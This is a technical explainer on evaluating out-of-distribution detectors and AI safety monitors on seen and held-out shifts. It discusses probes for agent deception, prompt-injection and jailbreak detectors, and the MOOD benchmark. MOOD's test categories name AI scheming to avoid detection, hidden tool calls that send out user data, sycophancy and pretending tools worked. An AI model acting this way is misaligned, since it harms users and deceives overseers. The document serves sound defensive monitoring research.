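# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on seen shifts and on held-out shifts

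## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input to a machine-learning system differs from the system's normal data, and flags the input when the score is high enough. Detectors are useful because models can fail on unfamiliar input without any outward sign. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it returned a digit with 91% confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on BBC articles and their summaries often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A detector that flagged the unfamiliar articles first would let the system decline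 them or pass them to a person.

The search for unusual data points is much older than neural networks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace it to 1969 and rightly complain that several fields have worked on nearly the same problem under different names.

### Normal relative to what

The reference distribution is the data that counts as normal, and an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from some other source. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the perfect detector as a function that returns 0 for every input from the reference distribution and 1 for everything else. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the reference distribution. For example, the same Python file is OOD for a system whose reference is English chat but normal for a coding assistant.

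The training data of large language models covers so much of the web that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, the boundary between inside and outside the distribution has become blurry. Python, for example, is familiar to a model that trained on a lot of it. The full training data is therefore a poor reference, and whoever builds the detector has to pick a narrower body of data and say which one it is.

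Being OOD is different from being rare and from causing errors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an OOD input as one to which the reference distribution gives a probability density below some small cut-off, such as a cooking recipe sent to a news summariser. The two definitions usually agree, but a message that a customer writes to the chat service as a sonnet is rare and still comes from the reference source. An OOD input also need not cause errors. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then ran it on Yelp reviews of businesses, which are clearly OOD. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4%.

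The running example is a general-purpose assistant with a monitor, which is a detector that runs on a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal states. The monitor's reference data is a large sample of English conversation. Python code, Swahili, text full of typos, and legal prose are four shift families, each a group of inputs that depart from the reference data in the same way.

Researchers often sort shifts by how they affect the correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual types. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a message contains typos. Semantic shift introduces classes the system has no label for, as when a flight-booking bot receives a request for meal vouchers.

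### From a score to a decision

A detector is a function s(x) that gives each input x a score, which is higher the less x resembles the reference data. The detector flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of reference inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The standard metric is the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random reference input, an interpretation central to Hendrycks and Gimpel's evaluation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

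Suppose a tester runs the monitor on 1,000 English messages and 100 Python files, with these (invented) results:

| Inputs | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English messages | 980 | below 0.5 |
| Odd but genuine English messages | 20 | spread from 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Most Python files | 90 | 0.80 |
| A few Python files | 10 | 0.95 |

Each of the 90 files at 0.80 outscores 980 of the 1,000 messages, and each of the 10 files at 0.95 outscores them all. The AUROC is (90 × 980 + 10 × 1,000) / 100,000 = 0.982, which looks excellent. A threshold that flags 1% of the English messages, or ten of them, has to fall in the middle of the odd messages' scores, around 0.90. Only the ten top-scoring Python files score above it, so recall at 1% false positives is 10%. If 2% false positives are allowed, the threshold can drop to 0.79, where recall is 100%.

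If a share f of the reference inputs scores above every OOD input and the rest score below every OOD input, the AUROC is 1 − f, but recall is zero at any false-positive rate below f. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can therefore miss every OOD input when its threshold is set to flag fewer than 1% of reference inputs.

Operators have reason to insist on a low false-positive rate. If an assistant handles a million messages a day and one in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise almost 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 1,000 true ones, so any single alert would probably be false.

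Real detectors can also combine a high AUROC with low recall at a strict threshold. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of human and machine-written text and tested it on another. The label there is "machine-written" rather than OOD, but the scoring is the same. One such pairing gave an AUROC of 0.920 but a recall of only 4.2% at 1% false positives. They attribute such failures to confident false alarms. In a related test on topics absent from training, 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts received a machine probability of 0.95 or more. Those texts fill the top of the ranking, where a strict threshold has to be set.

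Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, also criticize how thresholds are chosen. Image benchmarks commonly pair the reference set with one OOD set at a time and may pick a new threshold for each pair, whereas a deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. The researchers tested ODIN, a well-known detector for image classifiers, with small photographs in ten classes as the reference set, and fixed the threshold to flag 5% of the reference images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD set, 11.4% in a second, and 50.9% in a third, which consisted of photographed house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.899. They advise setting the threshold on reference data, or on separate OOD data that is not used in the final test, and then keeping it fixed.

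Papers disagree about which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts reference images as positives, so its "false positive rate" is the share of OOD images accepted as normal. When OOD inputs are the positives, the same term means the share of normal inputs flagged as OOD. Recall at a low false positive rate also requires enough negatives. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves recall at 1% false positives blank for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false positive would exceed the limit. Even with exactly 100, one unusual message determines the threshold.

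### Activations and linear probes

A monitor can look at the text itself or inside the model that processes it. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, a vector, and each of its layers computes a new version of that vector. These vectors are the model's activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector h and computes

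p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the model untouched. Geometrically, w is one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction h lies.

A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can predict a label from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) developed the method on image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Much of the appeal of probes as monitors is that they need little compute, because the training problem has no suboptimal local minima and the model computes its activations anyway.

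A text has many tokens and a monitor needs one score, so the detector has to combine them. Ren and colleagues average the vectors over the whole text. Hofmann and colleagues show with a toy case that averaging can erase the difference between normal and abnormal texts when their tokens differ but have the same mean. Averaging might hide a few lines of Python at the end of a long English chat in the same way. The alternative is to score every token and keep the maximum, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) do in *AgentDecept*, which uses probes on one model's activations to look for false reports by AI agents.

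The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. These results are limited because there were only 37 deceptive runs, the label is deception rather than OOD, and false positives are counted per turn while recall is counted per run. Even so, the pattern closely matches the invented table above.

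### With and without example outliers

What should s(x) be? One family of answers needs nothing except reference data. Three formulas cover most of it.

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, suits a system that already sorts inputs into classes. The classifier gives a probability p(k | x) to each class k, and low confidence in the best class counts as a sign of an OOD input:

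s(x) = − max over k of p(k | x)

Perplexity suits text. A language model fitted to the reference data predicts each token from the ones before it, and the score is high when the predictions are poor on average over the T tokens:

s(x) = exp( − (1/T) × sum over t of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The Mahalanobis distance works on activations. The builder computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of the reference activations, and scores a new vector h by its distance from the mean, stretched so that a step counts for more in directions where the reference data varies little:

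s(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

Each of the three methods detects some kinds of shift better than others. Arora and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with perplexity on 14 pairs of datasets. On news topics that the classifier had no label for, maximum softmax probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602. When the text moved from film reviews to Yelp reviews, perplexity scored 0.987 and maximum softmax probability scored 0.575, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. That makes sense, since the classifier was just as accurate on Yelp reviews and there was no reason for its confidence to fall.

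A detector that appears to use reference data alone may also have been tuned on OOD data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) brought the Mahalanobis distance into this field, using a separate mean for each class. With ten-class photographs as the reference and house numbers as the OOD set, the plain formula gave an AUROC of 0.939. The full method gave 0.991, but it combined several layers with weights tuned on a validation set that included house numbers. When the weights were tuned on artificially perturbed reference images instead, the AUROC was 0.955.

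The other family drops the pretence and trains on example outliers openly. The builder collects reference inputs and some inputs from elsewhere, labels them, and fits a classifier such as a linear probe to tell them apart. When the outliers are a broad mixture meant to stand in for whatever may turn up later, the practice goes by the name of outlier exposure. Ren and colleagues ran both families on their BBC summariser, with general web text as the example outliers for the trained classifier:

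| Detector | Data behind the detector | AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail news | AUROC on chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | reference only | 0.424 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | reference only | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| Logistic regression on the input | reference and web text | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Chat dialogues are very different from BBC news, so even the weakest detector does tolerably on them. News from another publisher is much closer to BBC news, and perplexity does worse than guessing on it because the model's summaries of those articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The trained classifier does almost as well on this news as on the dialogues.

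On a translation system from the same study, however, all three approaches failed to detect legal text, with AUROCs of 0.392, 0.511 and 0.485. The legal test set shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did. So legal prose may well be the hardest of the four families in the running example for the monitor to detect.

A control experiment by Arora and colleagues gives some reason to hesitate before training a detector on OOD examples, even though the table favors that approach. To estimate the best achievable score, they trained a classifier on most of the OOD test data and tested it on the rest. The classifier saw only word counts, with no word order and no language model. On the 12 pairs where the domain of the text shifted, its AUROC never fell below 0.967, and on several it was 1.000. These scores don't show that the classifier learned what normal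 text is like. To separate film reviews from Yelp reviews, it presumably needed little more than the words "film" and "restaurant".

The monitor on the English-speaking assistant could also rely on a few surface features. Brackets, indentation and the word "import" are enough to identify nearly every Python file, so a probe that detects them will score very well on Python files that weren't in its training data. But these features won't help it detect Swahili. A score of 0.99 on Python after training on Python therefore doesn't show whether the probe has learned to detect text unlike the reference data or only to detect Python.

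## Seen shifts and held-out shifts

Running the Python-trained probe on Swahili is one way to test whether it recognises text unlike the reference data or only Python, since a probe that recognises only Python should do poorly on Swahili.

A seen shift is a shift family with examples in the detector's training data. A test on a seen shift uses new examples from that family, such as Python files that weren't among the training files. A held-out shift is a family that the builder kept out of the training data and didn't use for any other choice in building the detector. The second condition is easy to break. If a builder trains without Swahili but tries the probe at ten layers and keeps the layer that works best on Swahili, then Swahili is no longer a held-out shift.

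### The two tests

Suppose there are k shift families, F₁ to Fₖ. Let s be a detector trained on reference data and all k families, and let s₋ᵢ be a detector built by the same recipe without Fᵢ. If x is a new example from Fᵢ and r is a new reference input, then

seen score for Fᵢ = P( s(x) > s(r) )

held-out score for Fᵢ = P( s₋ᵢ(x) > s₋ᵢ(r) )

Both are AUROCs, with ties counting as half. The seen-to-held-out gap for Fᵢ is the first minus the second. Because both tests use the same inputs, a family that is simply hard to detect lowers both scores, and the gap measures how much the detector gained from having examples of that family. (Dropping a family also shrinks the training set, so a careful tester tops up the other families to keep its size constant.)

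The standard way to get held-out scores is leave-one-family-out. With Python, Swahili, typos and legal prose as the families, it goes like this:

1. Withhold one family, say Swahili, along with anything made from its texts.
2. Train the detector on reference data and the other three families.
3. Fix every setting, including the layer, the way of combining tokens and the threshold, using only reference data and those three families.
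4. Score the Swahili texts against fresh reference data, meaning English messages that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Put Swahili back, withhold the next family, and repeat from step 1 until each family has had its turn.
6. Report each family's held-out score separately, next to its seen score.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) reverse this procedure in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, training on one outlier dataset and testing on all the others.

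Step 3, choosing the settings, needs the most care. The settings that do best on new Python, typos and legal prose may be ones that suit a detector that has memorised those three families. It is better to choose them with a second rotation inside the training data. With Swahili already held out, the detector is trained on Python and typos and the settings are tested on legal prose, then Python and typos each take a turn as the test family. For four families, this takes 12 extra training runs per candidate setting, which is little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a fine-tuned language model.

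Step 4 calls for reference data because an AUROC compares two groups of inputs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts, rather than OOD detectors, on a rotation of 17 datasets. Eleven of these contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so they have no AUROC of their own. Fomin therefore reports accuracy for each dataset and a single AUROC over the pooled predictions. The pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 different classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one need not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Testing every family against a common reference sample avoids this problem.

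The choice of metric can also create an apparent gap. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a detector for jailbreaks that end in a machine-optimised string. It tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays high. Only the alarm threshold is trained. They tested the detector with all five attack families available for setting the threshold, then with each family withheld in turn. In their high-sensitivity setting, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.846 to 0.51, while the AUROC went from 0.894 to 0.90.

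Most of that fall in F1 probably comes from the smaller share of attacks in the test data. The full benchmark has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, but a single family has only 100 to 312 attacks. A detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.80 on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, but 0.57 on 200 attacks and the same benign prompts. AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate don't depend on the mix, so they are safer for comparing seen and held-out scores.

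### How much to withhold

"Held-out" covers a range of tests, and some are much harder than others. For a probe trained on one collection of Python files, the grades might look like this:

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Examples | Other files from the same collection |
| Dataset | Python homework from a teaching site |
| Family | Swahili |
| Kind of shift | Plain English about events after the reference sample ends |

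The first two rows are tests on a seen shift, since the training data contains Python in both. The second test is still useful because it catches a probe that has learned to recognise the licence header at the top of every file in the first collection.

Shen and colleagues tested detectors of machine-written text on held-out domains and held-out benchmarks. In the first test, they held out one of the ten domains in MAGE, a large collection of human and machine-written text, and trained on the other nine. In the second, they held out a whole benchmark and trained on several others. Scores dropped in both tests, and dropped further when the whole benchmark was new. The larger drop would make sense if MAGE's domains were collected and formatted in similar ways that a different benchmark doesn't share.

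The table includes the bottom row because some kinds of shift are much easier to detect than others. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares detectors on several kinds of change in program code. When the language changed, a score based on the model's likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.9925. When the code came from a different time, no method got above 0.676. A tester who rotates only among languages would miss this weakness on shifts in time. But a poor score on a shift in time may only mean that the shift is hard to detect, so the seen score for the same family has to be reported beside it.

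Protocols with the same name can belong to different grades. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also has a leave-one-family-out test, for detectors of harmful flattery by chatbots, but its families are groups of related language models. The detector trains on flattery from two open-source model families and is tested on flattery from a third, where it scores 87.3%. On closed-source models it scores 79.5%. Both tests use text from models the detector wasn't trained on, but the behaviour to detect is still flattery, so neither measures how the detector would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

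Leave-one-dataset-out and leave-one-category-out are easy to confuse. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out, the classifier trains on every dataset except one and is scored on that one. Leave-one-category-out withholds all datasets of the same attack type together. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plainly harmful requests. If only AdvBench is withheld, the classifier can still learn what such requests look like from HarmBench.

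| Category | Accuracy, one dataset withheld | Accuracy, whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For harmful requests, much of the accuracy on a withheld dataset depended on having its sibling in training. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench lie unusually close together in the model's activations. For jailbreaks and indirect injection (instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other material that the model reads), removing the siblings lowered accuracy very little. On one email dataset, accuracy rose by 9.9 points without the other indirect-injection data. So datasets that share a category label may still give a classifier quite different inputs. Withholding one dataset tests a new family only if nothing left in training departs from the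 reference in the same way, and someone has to check that by looking at the data.

### Borderline cases

Python and JavaScript differ from English conversation in much the same way, with brackets, indentation and keywords. A high score on JavaScript would show that a probe trained on Python had learned something broader than Python, perhaps "code", but it would be little evidence that the probe can detect Swahili. It therefore makes sense to treat code as one family and hold out all programming languages together. If the reference data were Python, as it might be for a coding assistant, JavaScript and Java could reasonably count as separate families.

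The tester has to decide which groups belong to one family before seeing the results, from a description of how the inputs differ from the reference data. If two groups counted as one family whenever a detector trained on the first also caught the second, any success on the second group would make it part of the seen family, and no detector could ever pass on a held-out shift.

The case is harder when the attack is new but its source dataset is not. Fomin describes TaskTracker, an earlier activation probe for prompt injection, whose developers held out some types of attack but trained and tested on the same underlying datasets. If malicious examples in those datasets share a layout that benign ones lack, a probe can catch a new attack by its layout. Fomin's own test can have the opposite problem, since a new dataset may contain a familiar type of attack. A family is fully held out only if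 both its type of attack and its dataset are new.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, contains a set that its documentation calls a "held-out obfuscation evaluation". The set consists of 405 new attacks disguised in one of three ways: swapping letters for digits, replacing characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, or inserting invisible characters. This is a test on a seen shift, because all three disguises also occur in the training data. Shire and Kim acknowledge that the set measures sensitivity to known perturbations.

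As expected, DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model, caught 98.8% of the disguised attacks. The benchmark also has a set of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of specialised fields, which Shire and Kim filtered to remove anything close to the training data. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of the attacks phrased in programming terms at the same threshold. The phrase "held-out obfuscation" alone would therefore give readers far too much confidence in DistilBERT.

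### How a held-out family leaks in

A family of shifts can be absent from the training files and still influence the detector, most obviously through the threshold. If the tester picks the threshold that best separates Swahili from English and then reports recall on Swahili, the result describes a detector that nobody could have built without Swahili examples. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but it can still be affected if the tester uses Swahili to choose other settings.

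Early image detectors were commonly tuned using OOD images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced one such detector, ODIN, in 2017. ODIN modifies the maximum-softmax baseline by dividing the classifier's outputs by a constant T, the temperature, and shifting each image slightly, by an amount ε, in a direction that tends to raise the classifier's confidence more on reference images than on others. T, ε and the threshold were chosen using a set of OOD images.

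According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original ODIN method tried 21 values of ε on a validation set that was half reference images and half OOD images, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. Each test therefore used a slightly different detector, tuned to that test's OOD dataset. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found that the best ε changes with the OOD dataset even when the reference data stays fixed, and that a badly chosen ε can make ODIN worse than the baseline it was meant to improve. *Generalized ODIN* instead chooses ε using only reference images.

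*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) notes that several leading detectors on OpenOOD, a standard image benchmark, are still tuned on predefined sets of OOD images. This is milder than what ODIN did if the tuning images come from different families than the test images. But the choice of tuning set is still largely arbitrary, and the paper warns that detection results vary a good deal with it.

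When a linear probe's test isn't truly held out, the usual reason is that the layer was chosen using the test data. *DRIFT* (2026), which uses a model's activations to predict whether its answers will be true, picks the best layer for each setting in its main experiments. For its tests on new datasets it uses layer 19 throughout, because tuning the layer on the target dataset would break the held-out condition. In a comparison of four language models, Fomin selects each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the withheld datasets. On one of the models, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven such configurations, so the choice can change accuracy by several points. Selecting on the withheld datasets raises the held-out scores and therefore makes the reported gap between seen and held-out shifts too small.

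Sometimes leaks favour both detectors in a comparison. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compare their jailbreak detector with one based on perplexity in a sliding window. They give the perplexity detector its best window length for each withheld attack family, which favours that detector. But their main held-out results use a sensitivity setting that had already proved best on the full set of attacks, which favours their own. With that setting, their detector leads by 0.02 to 0.03 in F1. With the standard setting, the perplexity detector is level or ahead by up to 0.02. They disclose both choices, but the comparison doesn't establish which detector is better.

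Copies can also leak a held-out shift into training. A contract with typos added belongs to two of the running example's families, and if it stays in the typo set when legal prose is withheld, the detector still trains on legal prose. Shire and Kim prevent this by putting every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same split as the original. For their sets of new domains and formats, they also removed attacks that were too similar to the training data, measured by overlapping runs of characters. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that used an identical system prompt, so that one couldn't stay in training while the other was tested.

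Fomin's audit also found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one dataset is withheld, the copies in other datasets stay in training, so leave-one-dataset-out does not eliminate leakage from these duplicates, contrary to what Fomin writes. Removing them would probably lower the held-out scores, and Fomin expects deduplication to widen the gap if it changes anything.

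The last route is the base model, which was trained on a great deal of Swahili even if the probe built on it was not. This problem is worse for detectors of harmful behaviour, because off-the-shelf safety classifiers have usually been trained on large collections of known failures, and an outsider can't tell which ones.

### Withholding by construction

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, deals with this by starting from a narrow training set that deliberately leaves out known failures. Anyone using the benchmark may build a monitor only from a pretrained model and the data provided. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also considered discovering several kinds of failure that no existing monitor has trained on. That would be a research project in itself, and developers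 would probably train the new failures away in the next generation of models.

The main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from an existing collection, had a language model answer them with a specified degree of harmful intent, and used a second model to score the harm in each answer. A further 533,620 examples teach general instruction following. Seven test sets then contain failures that the training data is supposed to lack:

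| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends a tool exists or that a failed call worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses tools secretly, e.g. to send out user data | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning while avoiding detection | 1,006 |
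| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user's actions | 1,499 |

The first four sets have prompts unlike the training prompts, while the last three have ordinary prompts and only the responses are unusual, so the sets cover two kinds of shift in the sense used above. All seven sets differ from the training data, but some resemble each other, so anyone rotating the held-out family within MOOD would need to withhold the two tool-use sets together.

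An eighth set has 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their correct label depends on the detector's purpose. A pure OOD detector with English reference data is right to flag them, but any flag from a monitor meant to catch misbehaviour is a false alarm.

Feng and colleagues set the threshold by running the monitor on 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. The threshold therefore depends on about 21 conversations. The researchers use the same threshold for all the test sets instead of setting one for each failure.

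They also audited the benchmark for leakage. For each test set, they named the property that makes it new, such as "exceedingly flattering" language, and used a judge model to check sampled conversations for it. The judge found the property in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, most rates were below 1%, but the rate for jailbreaks was 2.9% and 4.0% in the two training sets, and the rate for "controlling" was 7.8% in the main one. If the sample is representative, 7.8% is about 6,600 conversations.

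Feng and colleagues attribute the matches in training mostly to mistakes by the judge. They may be right, but the example mistakes they print are all of the opposite kind, where the judge failed to recognise a test conversation. Real matches could also occur, since a model told to answer with some harmful intent could easily produce manipulative advice. "Controlling" is also the failure that a classifier trained on this data catches most often. The "Controlling" set is therefore best regarded as only partly held out, and the other six as better isolated.

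A second check found that test and training conversations overlap considerably in length and reading difficulty, which rules out two crude shortcuts. A detector could still use others. For example, the tool-use conversations open with a list of functions in a programming format, which would be easy to spot.

Most of the settings were also chosen without using the test sets. When Feng and colleagues add an OOD score to a safety classifier's score, they choose its weight using only data from the training source. The exception is how they extract activations for their Mahalanobis detector. They compared six methods on the seven test sets and adopted the best, which averaged 38.1% recall, while the other five averaged between 31.9% and 33.4%. They offer a sensible reason for this choice, which is that the method reads the last token, where the classifier was trained to make its decision. If they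 had chosen it for that reason before testing, 38.1% would be a proper held-out score. Because they chose it using the test results, the figure is probably somewhat too high.

Feng and colleagues also accept that the base models' pretraining text contains many of these behaviours. But they argue that a monitor learns which behaviours count as harmful from its later training, and that withholding failures at that stage resembles what happens when a deployed model misbehaves in an unforeseen way. They add that monitors trained on MOOD often miss the withheld failures, which wouldn't happen if pretraining had already taught them that those failures count as harmful.

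The reply works well for low scores. If a monitor misses secret tool calls despite everything its base model has read, it has plainly failed to generalise. High scores are harder to interpret. Flattery, for example, may be easy to separate from ordinary replies because the base model has already read about it. MOOD can measure how well a monitor detects a failure that was absent from its own training, but not how well it would detect one that was also absent from its base model's training.

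## Why a detector can learn the mark of one family

A detector can miss a held-out family even if its builder had unlimited data and made no mistakes. A classifier trained on English and Python learns to tell those two apart, and the best way to do that need not involve a general measure of how much an input differs from the reference data.

### What the training data determines

Let p_in(x) be the probability density of the reference data at x, and p_seen(x) the density of the training outliers. If the builder uses equal numbers of each, the classifier with the lowest expected loss outputs

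s(x) = p_seen(x) / (p_seen(x) + p_in(x))

which is the probability that x is a training outlier and not a reference input. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the equivalent formula for the probability that x is a reference input. They note that this is the ideal score if later outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. (Unequal numbers change the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.)

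The formula is undefined where both densities are zero, because it gives 0/0. It has a value where both are tiny, but training does little to make the classifier's output match it. The loss is an average over training examples, so the classifier's output in a region with almost no examples barely affects it. Swahili lies in such a region for a probe trained on English and Python. Its score therefore depends on how the probe extrapolates the pattern it learned elsewhere, and a linear probe extrapolates linearly.

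Extrapolation of this kind can go badly wrong. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a detector that learns from healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure, then meets someone whose blood pressure is very low. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that healthy readings follow a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10, and the sick patients' readings have mean 160 and the same spread. Then

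log( p_seen(x) / p_in(x) ) = 0.4 × (x − 140)

which keeps falling as the pressure falls. A perfectly ordinary reading of 120 gets a score of about 1 in 3,000. A reading of 70, five standard deviations below the healthy mean, gets a score below one in a trillion. The detector is far more certain that 70 is normal than that 120 is, although almost no healthy patient has a reading of 70.

To remedy this, Lau and colleagues add artificial anomalies spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. If half of the anomalies in the example are spread evenly between 40 and 240, the score at 70 rises above 0.999. They report consistent gains on five real datasets.

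I would expect much less from this remedy on text or photographs, and Bitterwolf and colleagues give the reason.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that scoring inputs by their reference density ranks them exactly as an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would. They use this to explain why density scores detect OOD images poorly: learning to tell photographs from static teaches a classifier little about other photographs. Random points also can't cover a large space, since even two possible values for each of 4,096 coordinates give 2^4096 combinations.

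Collecting more Python files doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on a detector's expected error when the real outliers differ from the training outliers. Some terms of the bound shrink as the training sets grow. Another is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of outlier, which is the least average distance that the mass of one distribution has to move to turn it into the other. That term stays the same however many Python files the builder collects. The bound allows a large error but doesn't prove that one occurs, so it helps to work through a case where every quantity is known and the detector fails.

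### A probe that points at Python

Suppose the reference activations follow the distribution N(0, I), meaning that they centre on zero and vary independently, with variance 1, in every direction. The activations of shift family k follow N(m_k, I), which has the same spread but a different centre, m_k. Every m_k lies at the same distance δ from zero.

Suppose we train a probe on reference data and Python data, which is centred at m. The log of p_seen(x)/p_in(x) is then m · x − δ²/2. This is linear in x, so no detector of Python, including a larger network, can do better here than a linear probe with weights w = m.

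To find its AUROC, project every input onto the direction of m. Reference inputs then have scores distributed as N(0, 1) and Python files as N(δ, 1). The difference between a random Python score and a random reference score follows N(δ, 2), so

seen AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now take a held-out family whose centre has cosine c with Python's. The cosine is 1 if the two centres lie in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. The family's scores centre on cδ, so

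held-out AUROC = Φ(cδ/√2)

With δ = 4, the results are:

| Test family | Cosine with Python | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 0.998 | 95% |
| Slightly aligned with Python | 0.2 | 0.71 | 6% |
| At right angles | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Pointing partly away | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.02% |

All four families are equally far from the reference data, and a probe trained on any one of them would detect that family with an AUROC of 0.998. The rows differ only because of the probe's direction.

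The strict threshold makes the loss much worse. A threshold that flags 1% of reference inputs is 2.33. Python's scores centre on 4, well above it, but the slightly aligned family's scores centre on 0.8, so only the top 6% of them exceed it.

The last row shows the same problem as the blood-pressure example. Python files might be longer than most English messages, and the held-out family might consist of very short messages. A probe that partly tracks length would then rank those short messages as more normal than ordinary English.

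In a space with many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size, which gives a held-out AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52. Real shift families aren't random directions, but a probe can only exceed that range on a new family if that family has something in common with Python.

### What several families share

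Suppose, then, that every family does share something. Write each centre as

m_k = a·u + b·v_k

where u is a direction common to all families and v_k is the mark of family k, a direction that no other family uses. All of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Let a² = 4 and b² = 12, so that δ is still 4. Any two families now have a cosine of 4/16 = 0.25.

A linear probe trained on K families pooled together ends up pointing along the average of their centres:

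w = a·u + (b/K)(v₁ + … + v_K)

Every family contributes the same shared component, so its weight stays at a. Each mark comes from only one family, so its weight drops to b/K. Projecting the centres onto w gives

seen AUROC = Φ( √(a² + b²/K) / √2 )

held-out AUROC = Φ( a² / √(2(a² + b²/K)) )

| Families in training | Share of squared weight on u | Seen AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.998 | 0.76 |
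| 4 | 57% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

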